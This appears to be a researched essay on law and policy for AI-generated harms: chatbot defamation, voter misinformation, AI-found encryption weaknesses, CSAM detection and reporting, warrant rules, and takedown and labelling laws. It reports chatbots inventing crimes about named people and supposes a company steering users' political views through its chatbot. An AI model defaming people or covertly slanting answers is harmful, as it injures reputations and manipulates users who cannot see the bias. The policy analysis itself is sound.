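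Intent is usually hard to prove, but AI may make it easier. Someone who downloads a hacking program leaves no explanation of why he wanted it. Someone who asks a model to write one has to describe what he wants, and if he includes the intended victim's address, prosecutors have good evidence of what the program was for. A more careful user would claim to be testing his own account. The police also need a reason to look at a user's requests, which they will usually get only after an attack.

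### False statements about people

Defamation law protects a person's reputation, which exists only in other people's minds. A false statement is therefore defamatory only if someone communicates it to at least one person other than its subject. Lawyers call this publication, though one email is enough. If Tom writes a false story about Anna, he defames her if he sends it to Ben, but not if he keeps it to himself or shows it only to her.

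Chatbots complicate this rule because they can defame someone even when no user wants them to. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, worked out within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

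In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial. She found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes and what he already knew. She also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and he had admitted he suffered no loss. The size of the audience was not among her reasons.

The ruling is convincing about Riehl, who was an unusually well-informed reader, but less convincing as a general rule. If a printed warning were always enough to avoid liability, a company could escape it however many people believed its chatbot. Other courts don't have to follow the decision of a single trial judge in Georgia.

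Later cases involve larger audiences. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that the AI summary above Google's search results showed people a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading this, the kind of loss that Walters could not show. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. The following month, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about how a German campaign group was funded. Grok had made that claim in a public post, so the court did not need to rule on private answers.

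Walters's case shows that the same answer can be both private generation and publication. Riehl, a journalist, asked a question alone and showed the answer to nobody, but OpenAI's system had still given him a statement that a named man was accused of a crime. If Riehl had run an open-weight model on his own laptop, it would be much harder to argue that anyone had communicated the accusation to him.

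### The same private answer, given to millions

Wolf River's complaint also suggests a weakness in the division between private generation and sharing. Each person who searched for the company saw the summary privately, and the company could lose customers without any of them passing it on. A hosted service that gives similar answers to similar questions can reach as many people as a newspaper.

Wrong information about voting can do harm without being shared. If a million voters asked a chatbot when and where to vote, and it gave one in ten of them a wrong answer (these figures are invented), it would misinform 100,000 people even if none of them shared the answer.

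If a chatbot gives thousands of voters the wrong polling date, none of them can tell that the others got it too, and election officials can't correct the error if they never see it. Readers would soon point out the same mistake in a newspaper, and everyone could see the correction.

A company could also deliberately steer its users by having its chatbot argue for one side whenever politics came up. Each user would see only one conversation and might mistake the slant for a single odd answer. Even a small effect on each person could matter in a close vote if the company slanted everyone's answers.

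Punishing users for any of this would make no sense, since they are the people misled. The company passes the material to other people and can correct a wrong answer for everyone at once, so rules for mass private answers should apply to the hosted service, even though each conversation is private. These rules would not help people who run a model at home, because a wrong polling date stays in every downloaded copy until its owner replaces it.

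### The encryption findings of December 2026

A dispute over encryption has recently forced the US government to choose between limiting what AI companies share and limiting what they generate. On 2 December 2026, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

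Somebody who could break widely used encryption could read other people's messages without telling anyone how, so a method for breaking it is dangerous even if it stays secret. Sharing the method would give more people the same power. But unlike sharing Tom's picture, it would also help potential victims learn which systems to replace.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted sharing. They told the government about the findings, limited access to them and withheld their methods. They have not named the affected algorithms, though they say newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

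This caution has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes experts trying to work out the secret from official guidance. One of them inferred from the algorithms the NSA flagged that the problem may lie in elliptic-curve encryption, a common type. Silence may protect less than it seems to if outsiders can narrow down the answer this way. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, fears that frightened organisations will take down important systems by rushing their upgrades.

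The NSA, which breaks codes and helps protect American systems, reportedly wanted to go further. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two unnamed sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported the request but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Proposals under consideration include security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and a "first look" for the NSA at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

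A pause limits generation, and the case for it resembles the leak argument about Tom's file. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. If a pause keeps a method from being developed, nobody can steal it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to take charge of such decisions.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Soghoian similarly told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

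The comparison with Tom fails here because his picture of Anna does not exist until he makes it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses have always existed. If American companies stop looking, somebody else can still find them. At most, a pause prevents a rival from stealing finished work, which gives defenders only as much extra time as the rival would need to do that work independently. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, do not expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. Most organisations will probably take longer.

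Withholding the methods while people upgrade is easier to defend than stopping the research, although outsiders cannot judge how close the companies are to a practical attack. Even a completed upgrade would not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded and could decrypt later.

The reported pause was possible without searching anyone's home because the NSA had to persuade only three companies, which ran the unreleased models on their own computers. That advantage will shrink as models that anyone can download become capable of the same work. The clearance proposal could also bar some non-American cryptographers from reading their own discoveries once the government classified them, according to one of the sources.

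## Can private generation be detected, and at what cost to privacy?

The company that runs a hosted service can report its users to the authorities, but nobody is in a position to report a man who generates images on his own laptop. Police usually learn of him only if he shows the images to somebody or if they search his devices for another reason. Finding him sooner would require searching the files of many people who have done nothing wrong.

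### How cases come to light

Steven Anderegg came to investigators' attention because of an Instagram message he sent to a boy, not because of anything he did on his laptop. Meta reported the message to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Investigators linked the account to him and searched his home with a warrant only after that report, according to the opinion that Law.co reproduces.

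Police found other makers because they were selling. Hugh Nelson, who turned ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, offered his services to an undercover officer in an online chatroom. In 2024 an English judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The same year, Danish police arrested a man they suspected of selling access to AI-made abuse images through a website, and by February 2025 the investigation had led to 25 arrests in several countries. A customer who pays a website leaves a record of the purchase even if he never shows the pictures to anyone.

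Victims report some cases. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That was more than in all of 2025, though some of the fakes may have come from ordinary editing software.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI-image prosecutions begin with sharing, a hosted service's report or an unrelated search. Even a good count would include only people the police caught, so it could not show how many others made images and kept them private.

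### What the report figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These figures suggest an explosion in AI-made abuse images, but most of the 2025 reports were about something else. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks them down:

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions, which gave police nothing to act on | 1.1 million |
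| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users working on or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploiting a child through chat | over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | over 133,000 |

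Amazon's reports came from checking material it had collected to train its models. Stanford CIS, a research centre that studies internet law, looked into the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025. All were hash matches with known images of real victims, and Amazon said none of the material was AI-generated. Finding these images before training on them was useful, but the reports provide no evidence about what people generate.

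That leaves about 182,000 reports of users doing something with AI-made CSAM or trying to make it. In about four-fifths of them, the user was working on an existing abuse file. Fewer than 40,000 clearly describe somebody generating, possessing or trying to generate new images. A person who generates images on his own computer would appear in these figures only if he later shared or uploaded them.

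AI adds to investigators' work more by creating doubt about what files show than by increasing the number of files. NCMEC's staff labelled about 158,000 files as AI-made between 2023 and 2025. They labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The companies that sent in the AI-made files had marked only about 11,000 of them as AI-made, and when a realistic picture arrives unmarked, somebody has to work out whether a child is in danger.

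Many reports also lack basic information. In 2025, more than a tenth of technology companies' reports did not contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened. For several AI companies, including Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI, this was true of more than half their reports. NCMEC says that xAI's reports improved in early 2026. A law that only required more reports could give investigators more to read without leading to more arrests.

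The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts material that is already online, so it cannot count images that stay on their makers' devices. Its figures are good evidence that sharing is growing. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records 311,610 confirmed reports of abuse material that year. Only 491 of the reports it received in 2025 contained realistic AI-made material, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

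### From a prompt to a report

Suppose Tom uses a mainstream chatbot instead of his laptop, uploads Anna's photograph and asks for a nude version. Before the model does anything, the company's software can compare the photograph with lists of known illegal images and check his words against a blocklist. It can also run a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether material belongs to a category such as "sexual image of a child". If the request passes these checks, the chatbot may still refuse it. If it makes a picture, another classifier can examine the result before Tom sees it.

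One bad request may be a joke or a misunderstanding, so companies also look at accounts over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy mainly about violence, explains that a pattern across several conversations can reveal a danger that no single message does. When OpenAI's software flags an account, trained staff read the exchange in context. They may dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for closer investigation. Users can appeal a ban.

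The company's next step depends on the age of the person in the picture. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it. They have no such duty for a deepfake of a 19-year-old, so the company could close Tom's account without telling the police or Anna.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder response for people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT. They see a warning and information about where to get help, and lose access for 24 hours. This gives people frightened by their own interests a chance to stop. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) says that repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

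OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The number of users reported is unknown and probably smaller, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same person or file. In the same six months, governments asked the company for the content of users' accounts only 146 times. Most of what the authorities learn about ChatGPT users therefore seems to come from reports that OpenAI sends without a request, so users' privacy depends heavily on the company's own rules about what to look for and what to pass on.

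### When should a company tell the police?

The law is much less clear about threats of violence than about CSAM. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI in California. They allege that the company flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested these claims or ever decided that an AI company has a duty to warn.

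The dispute also covers what OpenAI must reveal now. The provincial attorney general complained that the company would not hand over the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October, the province's privacy commissioner announced that OpenAI was also contesting a demand for its documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026).

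Since April, OpenAI's policy has been to notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. It applies this flexibly because someone planning an attack may never mention the target or the date. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Without knowing how many accounts its staff reviewed, or how many referrals turned out to matter, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

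A company's reviewers have to choose which of many troubling accounts to report to the police, and most people who write about violence never attack anyone. An attacker who seems obvious in hindsight may have been hard to pick out. A lower threshold for reporting would catch more dangerous users, but it would also send officers to the homes of novelists and people who were only venting their anger.

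### A billion prompts

Rare offences make this problem worse than most people expect. In the following illustration, all the starting figures are invented.

If users send a service a billion prompts and one in 100,000 is illegal, there are 10,000 illegal prompts and 999,990,000 lawful ones. A filter that catches 99% of the illegal prompts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the lawful ones would find 9,900 illegal prompts. Because there are so many lawful prompts, it would also flag about a million of them, so only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be illegal.

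Now suppose the company sends everything the filter flagged to a second, more careful program. This one confirms 95% of the illegal prompts and wrongly confirms 1% of the lawful ones. Human reviewers then check what is left, with the same accuracy:

| Stage | Illegal prompts still flagged | Lawful prompts still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% |
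| Second program | 9,405 | about 10,000 | 48% |
| Human reviewers | about 8,935 | about 100 | 99% |

The second program makes human review practical. At two minutes a prompt, people would need about 34,000 hours to read everything the first filter flagged, but only about 650 hours to read what the second program confirmed. But the company misses about 1,065 illegal prompts instead of 100. Its staff also read about 10,000 lawful prompts, some of them very personal, and this invades users' privacy even when nobody reports the prompts to the police.

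This works only if the two programs make different mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a scene from a novel about child abuse. If the second program wrongly confirmed 20% of the lawful prompts instead of 1%, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right.

The result also depends on where a company uses the filter. On a nudification website where one request in ten was illegal, about 99% of the requests flagged by the first filter alone would be illegal. Monitoring a site built for abuse therefore intrudes much less on lawful users' privacy than monitoring a general chatbot.

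Real accuracy figures are scarce. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, complain that platforms have had to rely on a few opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. They welcome OpenAI's publication of an evaluation of the classifier it released in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new child sexual abuse material. At invideo AI, another early tester, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These measures differ, so they don't show which company had more false alarms, but both companies still needed people to check the results.

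A false alarm can do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the photographs as abuse. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, according to a New York Times investigation.

### What would reach a laptop at home?

None of these checks works on local generation. If Tom makes the picture on his laptop, only something on the laptop or somebody who sees the picture could reveal it.

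In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to its storage service, and that staff would review an account after about 30 matches. Critics feared that governments would demand that Apple add other material to the list, such as political images. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

Even if Apple had gone ahead, its system would not have found Tom's picture, because the picture is new and not on any list. To catch it, the laptop would need a classifier that checked every image. At the first filter's error rate, about five of a person's 5,000 lawful photographs would be wrongly flagged. Many of those would probably be family pictures or intimate photographs that adults had taken of themselves, the pictures most people would least want a stranger to review. For a deepfake of an adult, the software would also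 have to determine that the picture was fake and that Anna had not agreed to it.

A device could instead block an image without telling anyone, as some copiers do with banknotes. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* calls for nudity blockers on teenagers' phones. Blocking intrudes on privacy much less than reporting does, and it could stop a 15-year-old who acts on impulse. It would do little against an adult who can install different software on his own computer.

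Police can also rely on tips and undercover work. Tom's girlfriend may see the picture on his screen, a repair technician may find it, or an undercover officer may meet him on a forum. These methods invade few people's privacy because they start with a particular suspect or place, but that also means they miss a careful man who lives alone and talks to nobody.

The last way to detect private generation is a search, but having an image model on a laptop is too weak a clue to justify one. Most of the private images police find will therefore turn up while they are looking for something else, and they will mostly charge people they already search often, as they do with drugs.

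### When may American police look at a flagged file?

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not stop a private company from examining files on its own service. Congress requires companies to report the CSAM they know about, but does not require them to look for it. If Congress did, courts might treat a company's scan as a government search, which would usually need a warrant.

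Under the private-search doctrine, once a company has reported a file, police may repeat the company's search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. Courts disagree about how that limit applies when nobody at the company opened the file.

*United States of America v. Peter Braun* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, shows what automated detection can lead to. In September 2020, Microsoft and Google sent NCMEC four reports about two uploaded images. Their software had found hash matches, but no employee had looked at the images. A Wisconsin agent traced the uploads to Braun's address, opened both files without a warrant and described them in an application to search the house. The search turned up discs that Braun had allegedly recorded of girls he met online, and federal prosecutors then charged him with producing child pornography.

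Judge Lynn Adelman ruled that prosecutors could not use the discs. He compared two older Supreme Court cases. In one, delivery staff opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, so a federal agent could legally reopen it. In the other, employees received boxes of films by mistake and read the labels. FBI agents broke the law when they watched the films without a warrant, because the employees had not watched them. Adelman thought a hash match was like the labels on the films. By opening Braun's files, the agent learned exactly what they showed, which neither company had seen.

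Federal appeals courts in New York and California had reached the same conclusion, while two others had allowed police to look without a warrant. One of those two, the Sixth Circuit, reasoned that a hash match reveals what is in a file more reliably than an employee's quick glance, so it made no sense to trust the glance more. The point about accuracy is fair, but Adelman answered that police need a warrant even when they are sure what they will find.

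A hash match might have justified a warrant if the agent had explained to the judge how reliable the method was, but he never mentioned it. Adelman also refused to excuse the mistake as an honest one, because the law was unsettled and the agent could easily have asked for a warrant first.

AI makes the warrant question more important because a newly generated image usually matches no known hash. The company has to rely on a classifier instead, and classifiers are often wrong. Even under the Sixth Circuit's argument, police would then have less reason to skip the warrant. If an employee looks at the image before the company reports it, police may look at it too without a warrant. Human review therefore makes a report more accurate and more useful in court, but another stranger sees the user's file.

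### Europe's disagreement about scanning

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only under a clear law and only as far as necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia violated Article 8 by requiring the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt encrypted messages, because giving the government access to a few suspects' messages would have weakened security for all users.

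Article 8 also protects victims. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement in a 12-year-old boy's name, and Finnish law gave police no way to make the internet provider identify the poster. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. Governments therefore need some way to investigate a known victim's complaint. Such investigations are much easier to reconcile with privacy than scanning everyone's files in case there is a victim.

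In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader law that would have let authorities order online services to scan for known and new abuse images, and for attempts to groom children, even in encrypted messages. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit such orders to people or groups already under suspicion and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, and negotiations with the Parliament followed in 2026.

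A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, which had let companies scan messages voluntarily, lapsed in April 2026. The IWF has campaigned for the EU to restore it.

Even the Commission's original plan would have been a poor way to detect private generation, because it concentrated on messages and files stored online. If Anna were 17, it might have caught Tom's picture when he sent it to Ben, but not while it stayed on his laptop. Detecting new images, as the Commission wanted, would also have required classifiers, which produce false alarms.

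### Does monitoring change what people ask?

People who know that somebody may read their questions might stop asking lawful ones. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government was monitoring the internet. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read, fell sharply after the news. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall over the same period, in several countries, in Google searches that people thought might get them into trouble.

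Both studies suggest that monitoring deters some innocent people, though neither could show why any particular person stopped. They also concern government monitoring of web searches. Unlike a chatbot company, a government can arrest people, and searches are usually shorter and less personal than conversations with a chatbot. The effect on chatbot users could be larger because they reveal more, or smaller because many already assume the company can read what they type.

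The people with the most to lose include survivors of abuse who want to describe what happened to them, and people attracted to children who want help to avoid acting on it. If they think a frank question could lead to a police visit, they may not ask anyone. OpenAI's warnings, which point users towards help, could reduce that fear, but only if users trust the company not to report them for asking.

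Other users will switch to a model on their own computer. Some will do so for privacy, but people who want to make illegal images have the strongest reason to switch. As local models improve and become easier to install, monitoring hosted services could catch fewer offenders while still exposing everyone else's conversations.

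## How well do controls on sharing work?

Controls on sharing can get a picture taken off a public website without a search of anyone's home. They are much less effective against private chats, uncooperative websites and copies that people have already saved. The main controls are publishing offences, duties on platforms to remove images, labels on AI-made material and bans on deceptive political deepfakes. Because the removal duties are so new, most of the evidence predates them.

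### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) imposes a duty on platforms and separately makes it a crime for a person to knowingly publish online a sexual deepfake that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. If the deepfake shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in public, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor. Threatening to publish a deepfake of an adult carries up to 18 months.

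Ben clearly publishes Anna's picture when he posts it on a public website. The Act does not define "publish", so it is less clear whether Tom does so by sending the picture to one friend.

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. Anna would have to sign a written request, say where the picture is, state in good faith that she did not agree to its publication, and give her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the picture down and make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies". The duty covers services that mainly host what the public posts, and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent, but not email.

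The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The FTC (2026) says that the duty covers messaging services and that each violation can cost a platform $53,088. The Act protects platforms from claims over pictures they remove in good faith, even if the pictures were lawful, and gives the person who posted a picture no right of appeal. A platform that receives a doubtful request therefore has good reason to grant it.

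Enforcement against platforms has so far consisted mostly of letters. The week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Meta, TikTok and X (ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). Its first warnings went to 12 companies that offer AI image tools and appeared to have no proper way for people to request removal (GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*). In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it does not seem to have sued a platform yet.

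Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act against James Strahler of Ohio, who the Justice Department believes was the first person convicted under it. He pleaded guilty to publishing deepfakes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, and received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Publishing a deepfake carries a maximum of three years, so his other crimes probably account for most of the sentence. Strahler had also harassed his victims with calls, voicemails and texts, which made him much easier to notice than Ben. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases are getting harder to prosecute (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026).

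Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image and its copies after a valid report. It allows the government to create a "do not share" list of abusive images so that platforms can recognise them. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* describes the 48-hour duty as already binding, but ministers often bring parts of an Act into force after it becomes law, as they did with section 138, the offence of creating a sexual deepfake.

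### Did the American law reduce posting?

A week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down bill in April 2025, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known deepfake sites, shut down. Its operators said a critical service provider had withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites. They used a synthetic control, the method Spencer used for Oregon, to compare the sections for deepfakes or AI-made images with other pornographic sections of the same sites.

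The law does not seem to have deterred people. One site's deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than expected, another site's AI section about 103 more, and a 4chan board for sexual requests about 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, and most seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

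These results show that the trade continued despite the threat of prosecution and the loss of a major site. They are weaker evidence for Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's suggestion that the law pushed people onto other sites. AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary ones. On one site the rise began in March, before the House vote, and 4chan was offline for part of April. The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour removal rule, so they can't show whether it works.

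### How much does speed matter?

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records that platforms file under the EU's Digital Services Act. The records covered illegal material of all kinds on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat in 2024. Delays between posting and removal ranged from days to weeks, and sometimes reached a year.

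Truong and colleagues then simulated about 10,000 users who reshare one another's posts. Removing illegal posts within hours greatly reduced how many people saw them, but removing them after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference. In the simulation, the share of posts still online after *t* days is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average number of days a post survives. After a week, about 3% of posts are still up if they survive for two days on average, and about 61% if they survive for two weeks.

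A 48-hour limit is short by comparison, but it starts when Anna reports the picture, not when Ben posts it. If she finds out after 12 days, the platform can obey the law and still leave the picture up for two weeks. The simulation also overstates how well removal works, because it deletes a post from every user's feed at once. In reality, anyone who has saved the picture can post it again.

Platforms have often ignored reports when they faced no penalty for doing so. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) describes a 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues, who reported some images as nonconsensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright, but three weeks later it had not removed the others. Copyright law gave American platforms a strong financial reason to act on a valid notice, and no similar federal rule covered intimate images. Repeating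 the audit now would be a simple test of the Take It Down Act.

Nobody seems to have published a count of wrongful removals under the Act. Truong and colleagues cite a report by the Future of Free Speech, a free-expression think tank, on comments that vanished from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. Some authors had probably deleted their own comments, and other comments may have broken a platform's rules, so these figures don't measure wrongful removals. Intimate images raise a different difficulty, because a moderator can see that a picture is sexual but not whether the person in it consented.

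### What hash matching can find

After a platform removes a picture, somebody may upload it again. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* suggests that platforms use hashes to prevent this. It also suggests sharing the hashes with NCMEC if the person shown is a minor, or with StopNCII.org, a service for adults. If Anna used StopNCII.org, the process would work like this:

1. Anna selects the picture on her own phone. Software on the phone turns it into a hash, a short string of digits, and sends only the hash, so nobody at StopNCII.org sees the picture.
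2. StopNCII.org adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating platforms.
3. When someone uploads a picture to one of those platforms, the platform calculates a hash for it in the same way.
4. The platform compares the new hash with the list. If they are close enough, it blocks the picture or sends it to a moderator.

The type of hash determines how closely a copy must resemble the original to be matched. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark, so shrinking a picture or brightening it slightly makes little difference. Meta's PDQ, for example, is a perceptual hash of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of these digits, and a common rule treats two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in no more than 31. Heavy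 cropping can push a copy over that limit. Congress may not have required perceptual hashing, since "identical copies" could mean only exact copies.

Like Apple's abandoned plan to check photos on iPhones, this method misses new pictures. If Tom asks the model for another nude of Anna, the pose and lighting will change, which changes the hash, so he could post a different picture every day without a match. Anna also needs a copy of a picture before she can hash it, so the method can't help if she has only heard that one exists. Hash matching is most useful when many people repost the same image.

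### Labels in China and Europe

Labeling content as made or altered by AI helps when the harm comes from a false belief, as with a faked news photograph. It does little for Anna, whose classmates may already know that the nude is fake.

China has the broadest labelling law. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, call it the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on AI content of every kind in public online spaces. Since September 2025, AI services in China have had to add visible labels to much of what they generate, along with hidden metadata (information stored in the file about how it was made). Users must declare AI-made content when they publish it, and platforms must check for metadata and warn viewers when they find or suspect AI. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must then record who received it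 and keep that record for at least six months, so the rules can reduce privacy even for users who never share what they generate.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act applies to "providers", which supply AI systems, and "deployers", which use them. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, notes that the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". An advertising agency would have to disclose a deepfake, but Tom would not, even if he posted it publicly for fun. Ben would not be a deployer either, because he only passed the picture on.

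| Who must mark or label AI-made content? | China's 2025 measures | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplies the AI | Yes, with visible labels and hidden metadata | Yes, with a machine-readable mark |
| A private person who posts it | Yes | No |
| A business that posts a deepfake | Yes | Yes |
| The platform that hosts it | Yes | No, though another EU law lists labels among the measures very large platforms can take |

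Chinese regulators have begun to enforce their rules. They acted against an undisclosed number of apps in November 2025 and named three in April 2026, including the video editor Jianying, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026). Their penalties for the three included warnings and orders to correct the problem. It is too early to judge the European rule on marking, because systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

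Figures on what platforms do are hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues examined 40 popular platforms in 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had published rules expressly covering AI-made content. Sekwenz found that the EU database where platforms explain their moderation decisions received about 153 million entries on "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million recorded removals, 19 million recorded making content less visible, and only 1.4 million recorded labels.

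Platforms said they had acted on their own initiative in 98% of these entries, so user reports played little part. But Sekwenz warns that the database counts statements, not separate pictures, and that a platform may have removed a synthetic picture for an unrelated reason. Platforms may also add many labels without recording them in the database.

### Do the marks survive?

Anyone can strip metadata from a file, and a screenshot does not preserve it. A watermark is harder to remove because the AI system puts a faint pattern into the picture itself. Software given the pattern can calculate how likely it is to have appeared by chance. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, explain that watermarking works better for images, sound and video than for text, which leaves less room to hide a pattern.

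A good watermark should survive some editing, but how well it resists deliberate removal depends on the watermark and the attack. A bigger problem is that many AI-generated pictures never had a watermark. Someone running an open-weight model at home can switch off the watermarking step or choose a model without it. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real, and if people come to expect labels, an unlabelled fake may fool them more easily.

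Susser and colleagues conclude that watermarks are more useful for estimating how much AI-made content a platform carries than for judging individual files. They compare this to testing sewage to track a disease. Even that estimate would be too low, since it would miss AI-made content that has no watermark.

### Why courts protect political deepfakes

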